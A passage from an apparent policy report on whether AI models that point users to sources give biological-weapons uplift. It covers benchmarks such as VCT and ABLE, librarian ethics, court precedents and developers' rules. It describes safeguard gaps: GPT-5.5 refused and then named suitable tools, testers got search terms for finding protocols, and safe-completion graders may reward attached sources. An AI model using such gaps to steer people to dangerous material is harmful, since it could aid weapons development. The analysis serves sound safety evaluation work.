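Each VCT question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would be right, on average, once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

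Experts also took the test, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and permission to use anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, reports that virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists.

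The experts' low score is good evidence that the questions are hard to answer by searching, because they knew the field's vocabulary and could use the web. But half an hour is a short time to search. Giving experts a day for each question would show how many of the answers cannot be found by searching.

The models' lead has since grown. The scores below come from SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Anthropic's September system card, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares 13 open models.

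| Version of the test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2025 | 22.1% | o3: 43.8% |
| Original, April 2026 | 22.1% | GPT-5.5: 52.0% |
| SecureBio's test, mid-2026 | | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 54% |
| Anthropic's updated set-up, September 2026 | 22.1% | Claude Opus 5: 55%; Mythos 5.1: 58%; Mythos 5: 59% |
| Revised test, text-only questions, November 2026 | 21.1% | Beam: 52%; GLM-5.2: 56.4% |

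Small gaps between models are not reliable, although the gap between models and experts is large enough to trust. When Anthropic updated its set-up for the test, Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. The last row also covers only 107 of the revised test's 279 questions, because the other 172 need images. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers report even the same benchmarks differently. No evaluation in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including its version of VCT, met more than 5 of 19 applicable reporting criteria.

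### What a search-resistant test leaves out

Suppose that silencing a railing involves 100 separate problems. A person can solve 70 of them with an hour of ordinary searching each, and the other 30 need expert judgment. A search-resistant benchmark covers only those 30. If a model cuts the search time for each of the 70 from an hour to five minutes, it saves the person about 64 hours, but its benchmark score stays the same.

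VCT can't settle whether finding information or troubleshooting is the greater barrier, because none of its questions test whether a model can find information. A high score shows that a model can troubleshoot, which makes it more plausible that answers matter more than pointers. But the score would be the same if finding information accounted for most of the uplift.

Some VCT questions may also be hard to answer by searching only because the searcher lacks the right term, as with the humming footbridge, though an expert would know most of the terms. Researchers could test this by giving experts a model's suggested search terms, but no other help from the model, and seeing whether their average score rises above 22 percent.

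Models may also score well by remembering material that searchers rarely reach. Reflection AI ran the test without tools, so the scores reflect what the models retained from training and could work out themselves. When a model recalls such material, the user gets a substantive answer, but part of its value may be that the user didn't have to find the material.

Models do point users to information when people talk to them freely. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The models avoided giving explicit protocols but, according to SecureBio, supplied "search terms" for finding existing ones. They also directed the testers to relevant databases after recognising that a request concerned a dangerous strain. SecureBio thought such general replies probably limit uplift for novices but could still help experienced people. GPT-5.5's VCT score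 of 52 percent does not measure this kind of help.

ABLE, one of SecureBio's newer tests, comes closer. It covers protein design with dual-use potential, and three of its nine tasks mainly require the model to find or choose something: an entry in a public database, a design program, and a program for checking the result. For the two programs, graders compare the model's recommendation with a list of suitable ones, so the model can earn full marks by giving only a name. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused one of these requests and then named suitable programs anyway, so its accuracy was higher than its rate of non-refusal. A safeguard test that counted only refusals would have recorded these replies as safe.

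### Tests that measure finding

Outside biosecurity, researchers have tested models' ability to find information much more directly. LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tests, includes a set of literature questions called LitQA, each of which depends on a finding in a particular paper. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes running LitQA with and without tools, with a limit of five tool calls per question. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the tools help the model. It doesn't quite measure how well the model can point users to sources, because the model is scored on its answer, not on whether it identifies the right paper. Models may also be close to the maximum score on the test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* includes LitQA2, the later version, in a set of multiple-choice tests and finds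 that models are nearing perfect scores on most of them.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how persistently an AI system searches the open web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a question writer might start with the number of clips on the Golden Gate Bridge, 26,000, and write a question whose scattered clues lead to it. At the launch, people working without AI gave up on about seven questions in ten after two hours, and OpenAI's Deep Research assistant answered about half. Those figures are too old to describe current assistants. Anthropic's September system card reports two other tests under "agentic search", Humanity's Last Exam and a research benchmark called DRACO.

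BrowseComp and LitQA reward a model for finding one hidden fact, but someone starting a project needs a good set of documents. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) uses a published review of 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, to test how well AI tools find articles, interpret each one, combine them, and propose future work. On this harmless subject, the tools could help a researcher find and read articles the tools could access, but they did not combine the literature effectively. The study also advises users to check whether older articles or whole publishers are missing from the results, and whether the tool was blocked from reading something.

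How a model searches greatly affects what it finds. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) compares simple keyword searches with a "deep research" system that reads a whole paper and then repeatedly follows up its references. Recall, the share of relevant papers retrieved, was about ten times as high with the deep research system. However, this system starts from a full paper, and a novice may have only a vague question. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) evaluates a method for having language models turn a research question into keywords and subject headings and combine them into a search that others can repeat, a job researchers often give to librarians.

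The test in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary request for help finding information. Seven models received messages, each with a false statement, from a supposed student who wanted search terms or study resources or from a supposed professor who wanted academic papers. The models objected to the statement, at least indirectly, in 65.3 percent of replies, and 29.4 percent of all replies mixed objection with agreement. Objections matter in such requests because a woman who asks for search terms about loose bolts needs to hear that the bolts may not be the problem. But the researchers rated only how the models handled the false statement, not whether the search terms or papers were good.

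*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on real questions from users and scored the credibility and variety of the websites that the models retrieved. It also scored the replies for dual-use risk. Built-in web search did not consistently improve the replies. A high credibility score is a good result for most questions, but for a dangerous one it would mean that the model had helped the user find a reliable source. Because the framework scores credibility and dual-use risk separately, it can't show how well models direct users to sources on dangerous subjects.

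These tests measure models working alone, mostly on harmless material. A model that finds 90 of 102 articles on the weather could be a useful guide, but only a trial with people could show whether someone following its advice would find more than they would with a search engine.

### Whether the safety thresholds cover help with finding

Developers use these benchmarks to help judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger protections. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the framework's baseline as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared.

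On a plain reading, this wording covers help with finding information. If a novice would have failed with the tools of 2021 but succeeds because a model names the right paper, the assistance is counterfactual. How often that happens depends on how long the novice is assumed to keep searching, which the quoted wording doesn't specify.

OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* treats GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in this field. Counting help with finding information could no longer change whether the threshold applies to these models, but it could change what their safeguards need to cover.

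Anthropic has two thresholds for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new weapons. Pointing users to sources could count towards CB-1 if it helped enough. It would rarely be enough for CB-2, because a reading list can't replace a specialist who devises something new. Knowing what to read is still part of what such a specialist contributes.

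Anthropic conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. None of the three automated tests it ran for that threshold measures how well a model directs a person to sources. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 percent, which o3 passed in 2025. The human testing was more informative about help with finding information. Expert testers called the model a very reliable partner for reviewing literature, but Anthropic's own science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to word questions that drew out useful information. The vocabulary problem evidently affects chatbot users as well as search engine users, so novices may get worse directions than experts from the same model.

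Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. Its critical level for biology, as worded in September 2025, covers uplift to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields, according to an update to its earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

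All three developers define their biological thresholds by what a model enables people to do, so help with finding information should count whenever it changes the outcome. But a company that relied on questions a search cannot answer as evidence could miss a model that crossed the threshold mainly by telling users where to look. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe a similar aim for their own work. They want to move beyond the question "does the model know biology" and measure whether it expands harmful capabilities.

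### A five-group trial

The four-group trial of models and key papers could measure how much pointers to information help users if it added a fifth group whose model may only tell them where to look. The success rates below are invented.

| What participants have | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% |
| Internet and a curated source list | 35% |
| Internet and a model that may only name sources | 33% |
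| Internet and an unrestricted model | 45% |
| Internet, the source list and an unrestricted model | 50% |

The unrestricted model adds 25 points without the list (45 − 20) and 15 points with it (50 − 35). The list therefore replaces 10 of the 25 points, or 40 percent of the model's effect. The model could have added those 10 points either by pointing users to the sources or by supplying the sources' contents.

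The results for the group whose model may only name sources resolve the ambiguity. Its success rate is 13 points above the internet-only rate, so naming sources accounts for 13 of the 25 points of uplift, or 52 percent. This differs from the 40 percent figure, which is the share of the uplift that disappears when people already have good sources, because 52 percent is the share that remains when the model may not explain anything. In this example, a safeguard that blocked every explanation but let the model name sources would leave about half of the uplift.

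The estimate of overlap also depends on whether the gains are added or multiplied. If the list and the model helped independently and their gains added up, 60 percent of people with both would succeed (20 + 15 + 25). But if the list improved only finding and the model improved only understanding, the gains would multiply, as in the formula for success. The list multiplies the success rate by 1.75 and the model by 2.25, so 79 percent of people with both would succeed (0.20 × 1.75 × 2.25). The invented result of 50 percent is 29 points below that, which suggests more overlap than the 40 percent figure does. Researchers should therefore choose between adding and multiplying before they see the results.

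A second model could restrict the first to pointers by checking each reply and removing explanations, but a technical term or a paper's title may itself give away part of the answer. Human reviewers would have to read a sample of the replies to see how much of the answer got through. All five groups would also need search engines with AI-written summaries switched off.

### How many people it would take

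For a trial with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference) at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for that significance level and power. Detecting the difference between 20 and 35 percent takes about 135 people per group.

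Detecting that the list reduces the model's effect by 10 points requires a much larger trial, because the estimate combines four uncertain success rates instead of two and the difference is smaller. With all four variances in the brackets and 0.10 as the difference, the formula gives about 695 people per group, or 2,780 in four groups. At the cost per person of Active Site's laboratory trial, this trial would cost about $35 million, so it would probably have to use on-screen tasks instead of laboratory work.

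The comparison with the pointing-only group needs fewer people. Distinguishing that group's 33 percent from 20 percent takes about 177 people per group, and distinguishing it from 45 percent takes about 255. A trial with 255 people in each of three groups (internet only, pointing only and unrestricted) would need 765 people, and more if it corrected for testing more than one difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of uplift recovered by pointing would still be wide, from roughly a quarter to four fifths, but it could rule out that pointing provides almost all of the uplift or almost none.

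Graded scores would further reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose graders marked each participant's work out of 100, the scores in every group had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the average scores differed by as much as the success rates above. Detecting a 15-point difference would then take about 28 people per group, and detecting the 10-point reduction about 126. However, the average score may rise without bringing anyone closer to finishing, as in Anthropic's 2025 trial, so a trial should report both the average score and how many people completed the whole task.

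### Measuring the search itself

Researchers could also record how long each participant takes to find what they need. In the footbridge example, they might note when the woman first writes down "vortex shedding" and when she first opens a paper that explains her hum. These times measure how quickly people find information without requiring anyone to complete the project. Researchers have to keep people who never find the paper in the analysis, recorded as still searching when time ran out, because dropping them would make a difficult search look quick. The measure works less well when participants use an unrestricted model, which may explain the hum so fully that the woman never opens a paper.

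Developers already publish estimates of time saved, but not of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days. Nobody did the work without the model, and the estimate combines time spent on searching, analysis and writing.

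Most of this research could use harmless subjects, so that refusals don't distort the results and other researchers can repeat the work openly. The humming railing would suit it well because it has unfamiliar terms, misleading search results and few useful papers. But the harmless subject has to be as hard to search as the dangerous one it replaces, since pointing adds little where P(find) is already high. Researchers could run a small pilot to choose subjects with different values of P(find), and a few vetted specialists could privately judge which of them resembles the dangerous case. Even a good match can't reproduce the situation of someone who is afraid to ask a colleague for advice.

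Some questions may still require a dangerous subject. The source list then becomes the most sensitive part of the trial, because a ranked list of the most useful public documents would save an attacker the work of searching, while a benchmark question may reveal little by itself. Researchers would need to keep the list off networked computers, let vetted participants read it only in a supervised room, and publish success rates without document titles or search terms. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from its contents, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

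The list will be imperfect even if it stays secret. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* found that the reference lists people write are incomplete and often include off-topic papers. If graders gave credit only for sources on the list, a model would lose marks for recommending a better paper that the curators had missed. Specialists should therefore judge every new source that participants or models suggest, without knowing which group it came from. On a dangerous subject, adding the good sources to the secret list would make it more hazardous.

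## How librarians and courts have treated pointing to dangerous material

Reference librarians have argued since the 1970s about how far someone who only names a source is responsible for what the reader does with it, and American judges and legislators have dealt with closely related cases. Capability thresholds don't settle this question, because they depend on what a model's help enables people to do.

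### A bomb question at thirteen reference desks

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, published the experiment that started the argument. *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003) recounts that he went to six public and seven academic libraries, made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, and asked for material on building a small bomb. He then asked whether the bomb could blow up a suburban house. He also tried to seem like a person of questionable character.

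None of the thirteen librarians refused Hauptman on ethical grounds. *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts* (Holt, 2003) describes their help as "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)". Thirteen is a small sample, though. If one in five librarians would have refused, there was still a 5.5 percent chance (0.8 to the power of 13) that none of the thirteen would. The result makes it very unlikely that most librarians of the time would have refused, but a sizeable minority might have.

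Robert Dowd later repeated the experiment with a question about preparing an illegal drug. A textbook passage quoted in a library student's blog post, auldschoollibrarian's *Making assumptions about patrons* (2009), treats both experiments as raising the question of whether librarians can be totally neutral or should consider the social consequences of the information they provide. In Slovenia, Južnič, Urbanija and colleagues (2001) tested public librarians with three disputed topics: suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses. In *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, they concluded that the problem was the quality of the reference service and not any ethical difficulty.

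Librarians who gave Hauptman ineffective help with his question about bombs may have been reluctant, or they may have been just as bad at answering harmless questions. *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, by Agosto and Anderton, cites a series of older studies in which libraries answered only 50 to 60 percent of ordinary factual questions correctly. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask the same librarians an equally hard but harmless question. Hauptman's design, as Rootes describes it, had no such comparison, so it has the same weakness as an uplift study without an internet-only group.

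### Pointing as good service

The American Library Association's code of ethics commits librarians to "the highest level of service to all library users". The blog's author argues that refusing to help Hauptman or Dowd would have violated this principle and the next one, on intellectual freedom and resisting censorship. The code also requires librarians to protect readers' confidentiality and keep their personal convictions separate from their professional duties.

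The association's guidelines for reference staff go further and make navigational help a mark of good work. In a passage that Agosto and Anderton quote, the good librarian "offers pointers, detailed search paths (including complete URLs)" and names the resources used, so that people can answer similar questions themselves. This also means a pointer can be riskier than it looks, because someone who has learned where to find a field's literature can return to it with later questions without asking anyone.

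Librarians don't always follow the guidelines. Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each five easy questions. Of the 125 answers, 117 were correct, but 86 came with no source and only seven with a complete one. Librarians named sources more often when they had to look something up. Seventeen of the 25 mentioned a source for the population of Montana, compared with two for the date of Valentine's Day.

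For harder questions, librarians have long drawn a line much like the one between navigational help and substantive answers. Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, advises librarians to help people find and use sources but to avoid interpreting them or recommending a course of action. A librarian who followed this advice would give the woman with the humming footbridge the study of the Christchurch car park, show her how to search an acoustics index, and let an engineer diagnose her railing. Bunge admits that the line between explaining how to use a reference work and interpreting an entry in it "is often a fine one".

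He draws the line to protect readers from librarians' mistakes. Librarians are trained to find documents, but most aren't competent to give legal or medical advice, and a wrong interpretation could hurt the person asking. Pointing to a source is more cautious because it keeps librarians within their competence. Since the rule does nothing to protect other people from the reader, it offers little support for the idea that a model may safely name sources on any subject as long as it explains nothing.

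Librarians also take it seriously when a library makes material harder to find. Edili's *Ethical dilemmas for librarians and other information workers*, a database of case studies, includes a case in which the head of a clinic asks the local library to remove its books about suicide because they might tempt patients. One possible compromise is to keep the books but take them off the open shelves, so that readers have to order them. The database classes this as mild censorship, since where a library puts a book can encourage or impede its use.

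John Swan, a librarian at Bennington College, describes a stranger example from art history in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, a journal issue edited by Hauptman (1991). Two scholars, Gordon Moran and Michael Mallory, disputed the traditional attribution of a famous fresco in Siena, and accused a research library in Florence of indexing articles that supported it while leaving out articles that challenged it. The library put some of Moran's writings in a folder labelled "Miscellanea Moran". The folder was open to any visitor, but there was no cross-reference to it from the painter or the fresco, so visitors had to know it existed. The library also filed a newsletter issue summarising the dispute there, and one of its own staff couldn't find it when a visiting scholar asked for it.

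The library blamed a staff shortage, and Swan believed the accusation but had not examined the evidence himself. Whatever the cause, the missing index entries kept readers from the articles almost as well as locking them away would have. If so, restoring the entries, or having a model recommend the articles, also makes a real difference to what readers can do. Librarians who consider missing entries censorship therefore can't consistently treat pointing readers to material as harmless just because the material was already public.

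### Neutrality, privacy and foreseeable harm

Hauptman argued that the librarians who helped him had used their professional role as an excuse. He held that they were still responsible for harm they could foresee, and that the community's safety outweighed a stranger's claim to their help.

Some of the replies were based on claims about how people use what they read. Dorothy Broderick, quoted by Bunge, wrote that most people with access to all points of view choose whatever is least destructive, and that she worried far more about decisions made in ignorance. Swan replied that "reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". Both are probably right about the great majority of readers. But Hauptman's case concerns a man who has just asked whether his bomb would destroy a house, and a claim about most people can't show that a librarian should help him.

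The privacy argument is harder to answer, because officials had already tried to use library records to find dangerous people. Rhoda Garoogian, in the issue Hauptman edited, reports that in 1970 government agents began asking libraries who had borrowed books on explosives. In Milwaukee, the librarian handed over the records after the city attorney ruled that they were public. The Atlanta library refused without a subpoena. The library association adopted a confidentiality policy the same year and then lobbied for legal protection. By 2003, according to Holt, 49 states gave library users some such protection.

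Holt gives an example of an innocent reader who came under suspicion. A woman in Raleigh, North Carolina, used a shared computer at her apartment complex to read an article headlined "Bomb School," a local newspaper's investigation of demolitions training at a military base. Somebody noticed, and the police came to see her some days later. Holt adds that Hauptman himself might have been a novelist working on a thriller, and he was in fact a researcher.

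Bunge argued that the conflict is between a librarian's special duty to the person at the desk and everyone's ordinary duty not to help injure others, not between professional and personal ethics, as Hauptman had described it. He thought a librarian with religious objections to birth control should still help a reader find books about it, so purely personal beliefs can't set the limits of the service. In his view, professional duties exist because they serve a democratic society, and it would make no sense for them to require help with violence.

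Bunge proposed weighing how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. A librarian may refuse with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the person intends an illegal or injurious use, but not on a vague suspicion. It is unclear whether the librarians in Hauptman's experiment could have refused on this standard, since an unsavoury manner and a question about a house are more than a vague suspicion but less than knowledge. Bunge also suggested asking what would follow if every librarian did the same. If students expected librarians to report them for plagiarism, they would stop asking for help, and the harm to them could outweigh the cheating prevented.

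### Legal precedents on publishing, linking and instructing

Hauptman's librarians faced criticism but no legal action. American law has come closer to the question in two court cases and a statute.

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a monthly magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no access to classified documents, and the magazine said he had assembled the article from public material. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted nuclear data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it allows the government to seek an injunction. But the First Amendment almost always rules out court orders that block publication in advance, known as prior restraints. Judge Robert Warren therefore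 also applied a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, under which the government had to show that publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country. He found that the government had met both this test and the Act's standard, and he issued a preliminary injunction.

Judge Warren's reasons bear directly on help with finding information. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a weapon takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also gave weight to the writer's expertise in telling relevant public facts from irrelevant ones. Warren thus recognised the value of a shortlist and of ruling out dead ends, almost exactly as the arithmetic of searching would suggest. He did not rely on that alone, because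 he also believed the article contained important concepts that were not public.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article that November. The appeals court never ruled on whether Warren had been right, so his opinion remains one trial judge's thoughtful view and binds no other court.

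*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) dealt with pointing itself. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that makes it illegal to offer such programs to the public. When a judge ordered him to take the program down, he kept up links to other sites that had it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, then banned the links as well. He held that a person is liable for a link only if there is clear and convincing evidence of three things:

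- the person knows that the offending material is on the linked site;
- the person knows that the material may not lawfully be offered;
- the person creates or maintains the link for the purpose of spreading it.

The appeals court upheld the ban, reasoning that a link is partly speech, because it conveys an address, and partly a mechanism, because a click brings the material to the user's screen. A restriction aimed at the mechanism must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test as strict as Kaplan's, but it rejected Corley's argument that a court can ban a link only if the person who posted it intended to cause harm.

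Corley compared himself to a newspaper that prints the address of a shop selling obscene books. The judges answered that the authorities can stop a shop before it sells many copies, while a link makes the material available worldwide at once. They justified the ban only by what a link does when someone clicks it, so their reasoning doesn't apply to someone who gives the title of a book. It also depends on the linked material being unlawful to offer, and most documents that could help an attacker are lawful to publish.

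A 1999 federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about their manufacture or use. Either is a crime if the person intends the teaching or information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to someone "knowing that such person intends" to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2003 a federal court in California sentenced the owner of a political website to a year in prison after he pleaded guilty to distributing such information with the intent the law prohibits.

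The statute covers information that concerns manufacture or use "in whole or in part", which is broad enough that a prosecutor might try to apply it to an annotated reading list. It is limited almost entirely by the speaker's state of mind, so a terrorist can commit a crime by distributing the same page that a chemistry teacher distributes legally. If the law had existed in 1976, suspicion alone would not have made the librarians Hauptman visited guilty under it. Bunge reached nearly the same standard for when a librarian may ethically refuse to help, but his covers a wider range of harms than federal crimes of violence.

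### What carries over to a language model

A librarian can ask why someone wants the information, watch how the person reacts, and remember their face, but these advantages are easy to exaggerate. Samuel Rothstein, quoted by Bunge, described reference librarians as serving "anonymous clients whose needs and capabilities they cannot really know", quickly and in full public view. The librarians Hauptman approached could observe his demeanour, but it didn't stop them from helping him.

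An AI assistant can also ask why someone wants the information, but a user it refuses can open a new conversation and give a more convincing reason within a minute, whereas Hauptman would have had to walk to another library. Privacy also makes asking less embarrassing, which helps someone with a frightening diagnosis, but also someone with harmful intent who would never have asked a person.

A larger difference between librarians and AI models is scale. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about a dangerous subject means harm. A librarian who hears one such question a month would go more than 800 years, on average, before hearing one from someone who means harm. A model that receives a million such questions will get about a hundred from people who do. Its developer can be almost certain that some of the people asking are dangerous without knowing which.

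Hauptman's standard and the statute's then lead to different conclusions. Harm to somebody is plainly foreseeable, so a developer who accepted Hauptman's view would be responsible for reducing it. The statute requires knowledge about a particular person, which a statistic about a million users does not provide. The two standards rarely lead to such clearly different conclusions at a library desk, because a librarian who foresees harm usually has a particular reader in mind.

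A rule of refusing anyone who says something suspicious would also make many mistakes. Suppose half of the hundred dangerous users say something suspicious, and so does 1 percent of everyone else. The rule would turn away 50 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. Each refused user would have only a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, far short of the knowledge Bunge asks for. The seriousness of the harm, his other consideration, could still justify refusing if a single success might kill thousands, but hardly if the worst likely outcome is a broken window. A librarian can ask only hypothetically what would happen if everyone acted the same way, but a developer's rule does apply to everyone who asks.

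Libraries and chatbot companies differ most in the records they keep. Bunge recommends that libraries limit how long they keep records of searches, who can see them, and whether they identify the reader. A chatbot company often holds the whole conversation and can notice when individually harmless requests add up to a plan over several weeks. It may even find a plain statement of intent. If an employee reads such a statement and the company goes on supplying relevant information, it is much closer to the situation the statute describes than a librarian would ever be. But the agents wanted records like these in 1970, and people who expect someone to read their questions may stop asking about legitimate subjects.

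The court cases apply less well to AI assistants than the library debate does, partly because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private companies. A developer that declines to name a source is not imposing a prior restraint, so it may withhold information that no court could forbid a magazine to print. *Corley* is most relevant to assistants that show clickable links. But Kaplan's test depends on knowledge and purpose, and an assistant may choose a link seconds before the user sees it, without anyone at the company knowing what is on the page.

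## What developers' rules say about naming sources

Which sources a chatbot names depends mostly on its developer's rules. Two sets are public and detailed enough to compare. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company calls it the foundational document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is".

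### Steps, resources and public facts in the Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them broadly similar, with the fundamental red lines unchanged. The October 2025 version is therefore still a reasonable guide to the detailed rules, though not to their current wording.

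In that version, OpenAI (2025) forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. The ban covers any steps for creating, obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when the question is educational or historical. If information also has legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out procedures, calculations and any strategic advice that would make harm more likely. It may also suggest "alternative approaches or resources".

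OpenAI's rule on hazardous information mentions sources only once, as "resources" to offer in place of dangerous content. Two other rules in the same document have stricter provisions that this one lacks. The ban on sexual content involving minors also explicitly forbids the model to point users to such content by offering "alternative ways to access" it. The privacy rule forbids giving out private facts about a person even if they are available somewhere online.

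OpenAI's position on public information has also changed. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told the model to provide information by default if it was generally easy to find online. The 2025 rule has no such default. Elsewhere in the 2025 document, though, OpenAI accepts that withholding everything that could be used for harm would be impractical. In its example, the model should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods are common, even though a thief could ask the same question.

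Two changes in the 2026 version could support a stricter approach to naming sources. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A user opening a source the model has just recommended is an easily foreseeable consequence. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around prohibitions "through delegation or indirect action". A strict reader could apply it to a model that names the source of instructions it may not give. However, the wording seems aimed at agents that pass forbidden work to other programs, and few readers would look there for a rule about references.

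### What the constitution leaves to judgment

Anthropic's constitution has few absolute rules. One is that Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For most other requests, Claude has to weigh several considerations. *Claude's Constitution*, an online summary, lists the probability of harm, its severity, the benefit, and counterfactual impact, meaning how much Claude's help changes what would have happened without it.

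Under that consideration, public availability is a matter of degree, since a public document can take minutes or weeks to find. But none of the four considerations distinguishes naming a source from stating what it contains. The phrase "meaningful assistance" doesn't either, and a single title could qualify if it was all the user lacked.

Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, which might cover references. The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds the constitution's description of them very brief and abstract, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. One of the few examples he found was guidance on where to draw the line when giving medical, legal or psychological advice.

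Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A rule against giving steps is easy to apply, but it allows a reply that names the best place to find them. Relying on the model's judgment can catch such a reply, but the model may answer differently from one conversation to the next. Models also don't always follow written rules. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

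### How safe-completion training scores a reply

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

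Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead of the request. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI assigns each safety-related request to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has its own written policy. A reasoning model receives the request together with the policy, and writes out its reasoning and a reply.
2. Another model checks the replies against the policy, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones.
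3. The model in training learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy. It learns to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.
4. The model then practises on further requests. One grader scores the safety of each reply, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The model's reward is *r* = *h* × *s*.

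Helpfulness can be direct, if the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, if it offers useful alternatives or explains a refusal well. The reward multiplies the two scores, so a reply has to do reasonably well on both. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
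| General explanation and the best source | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Whether safe-completion training encourages models to name sources depends on how graders treat references. The graders score a reply from the request and the reply's final text, not from the documents it names. If the grader rates a title as harmless, the model learns to add one. Naming the source gets a lower reward than the general explanation alone only if it lowers the safety score below 0.625, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5, the reward for the general explanation.

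Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 of the requests.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
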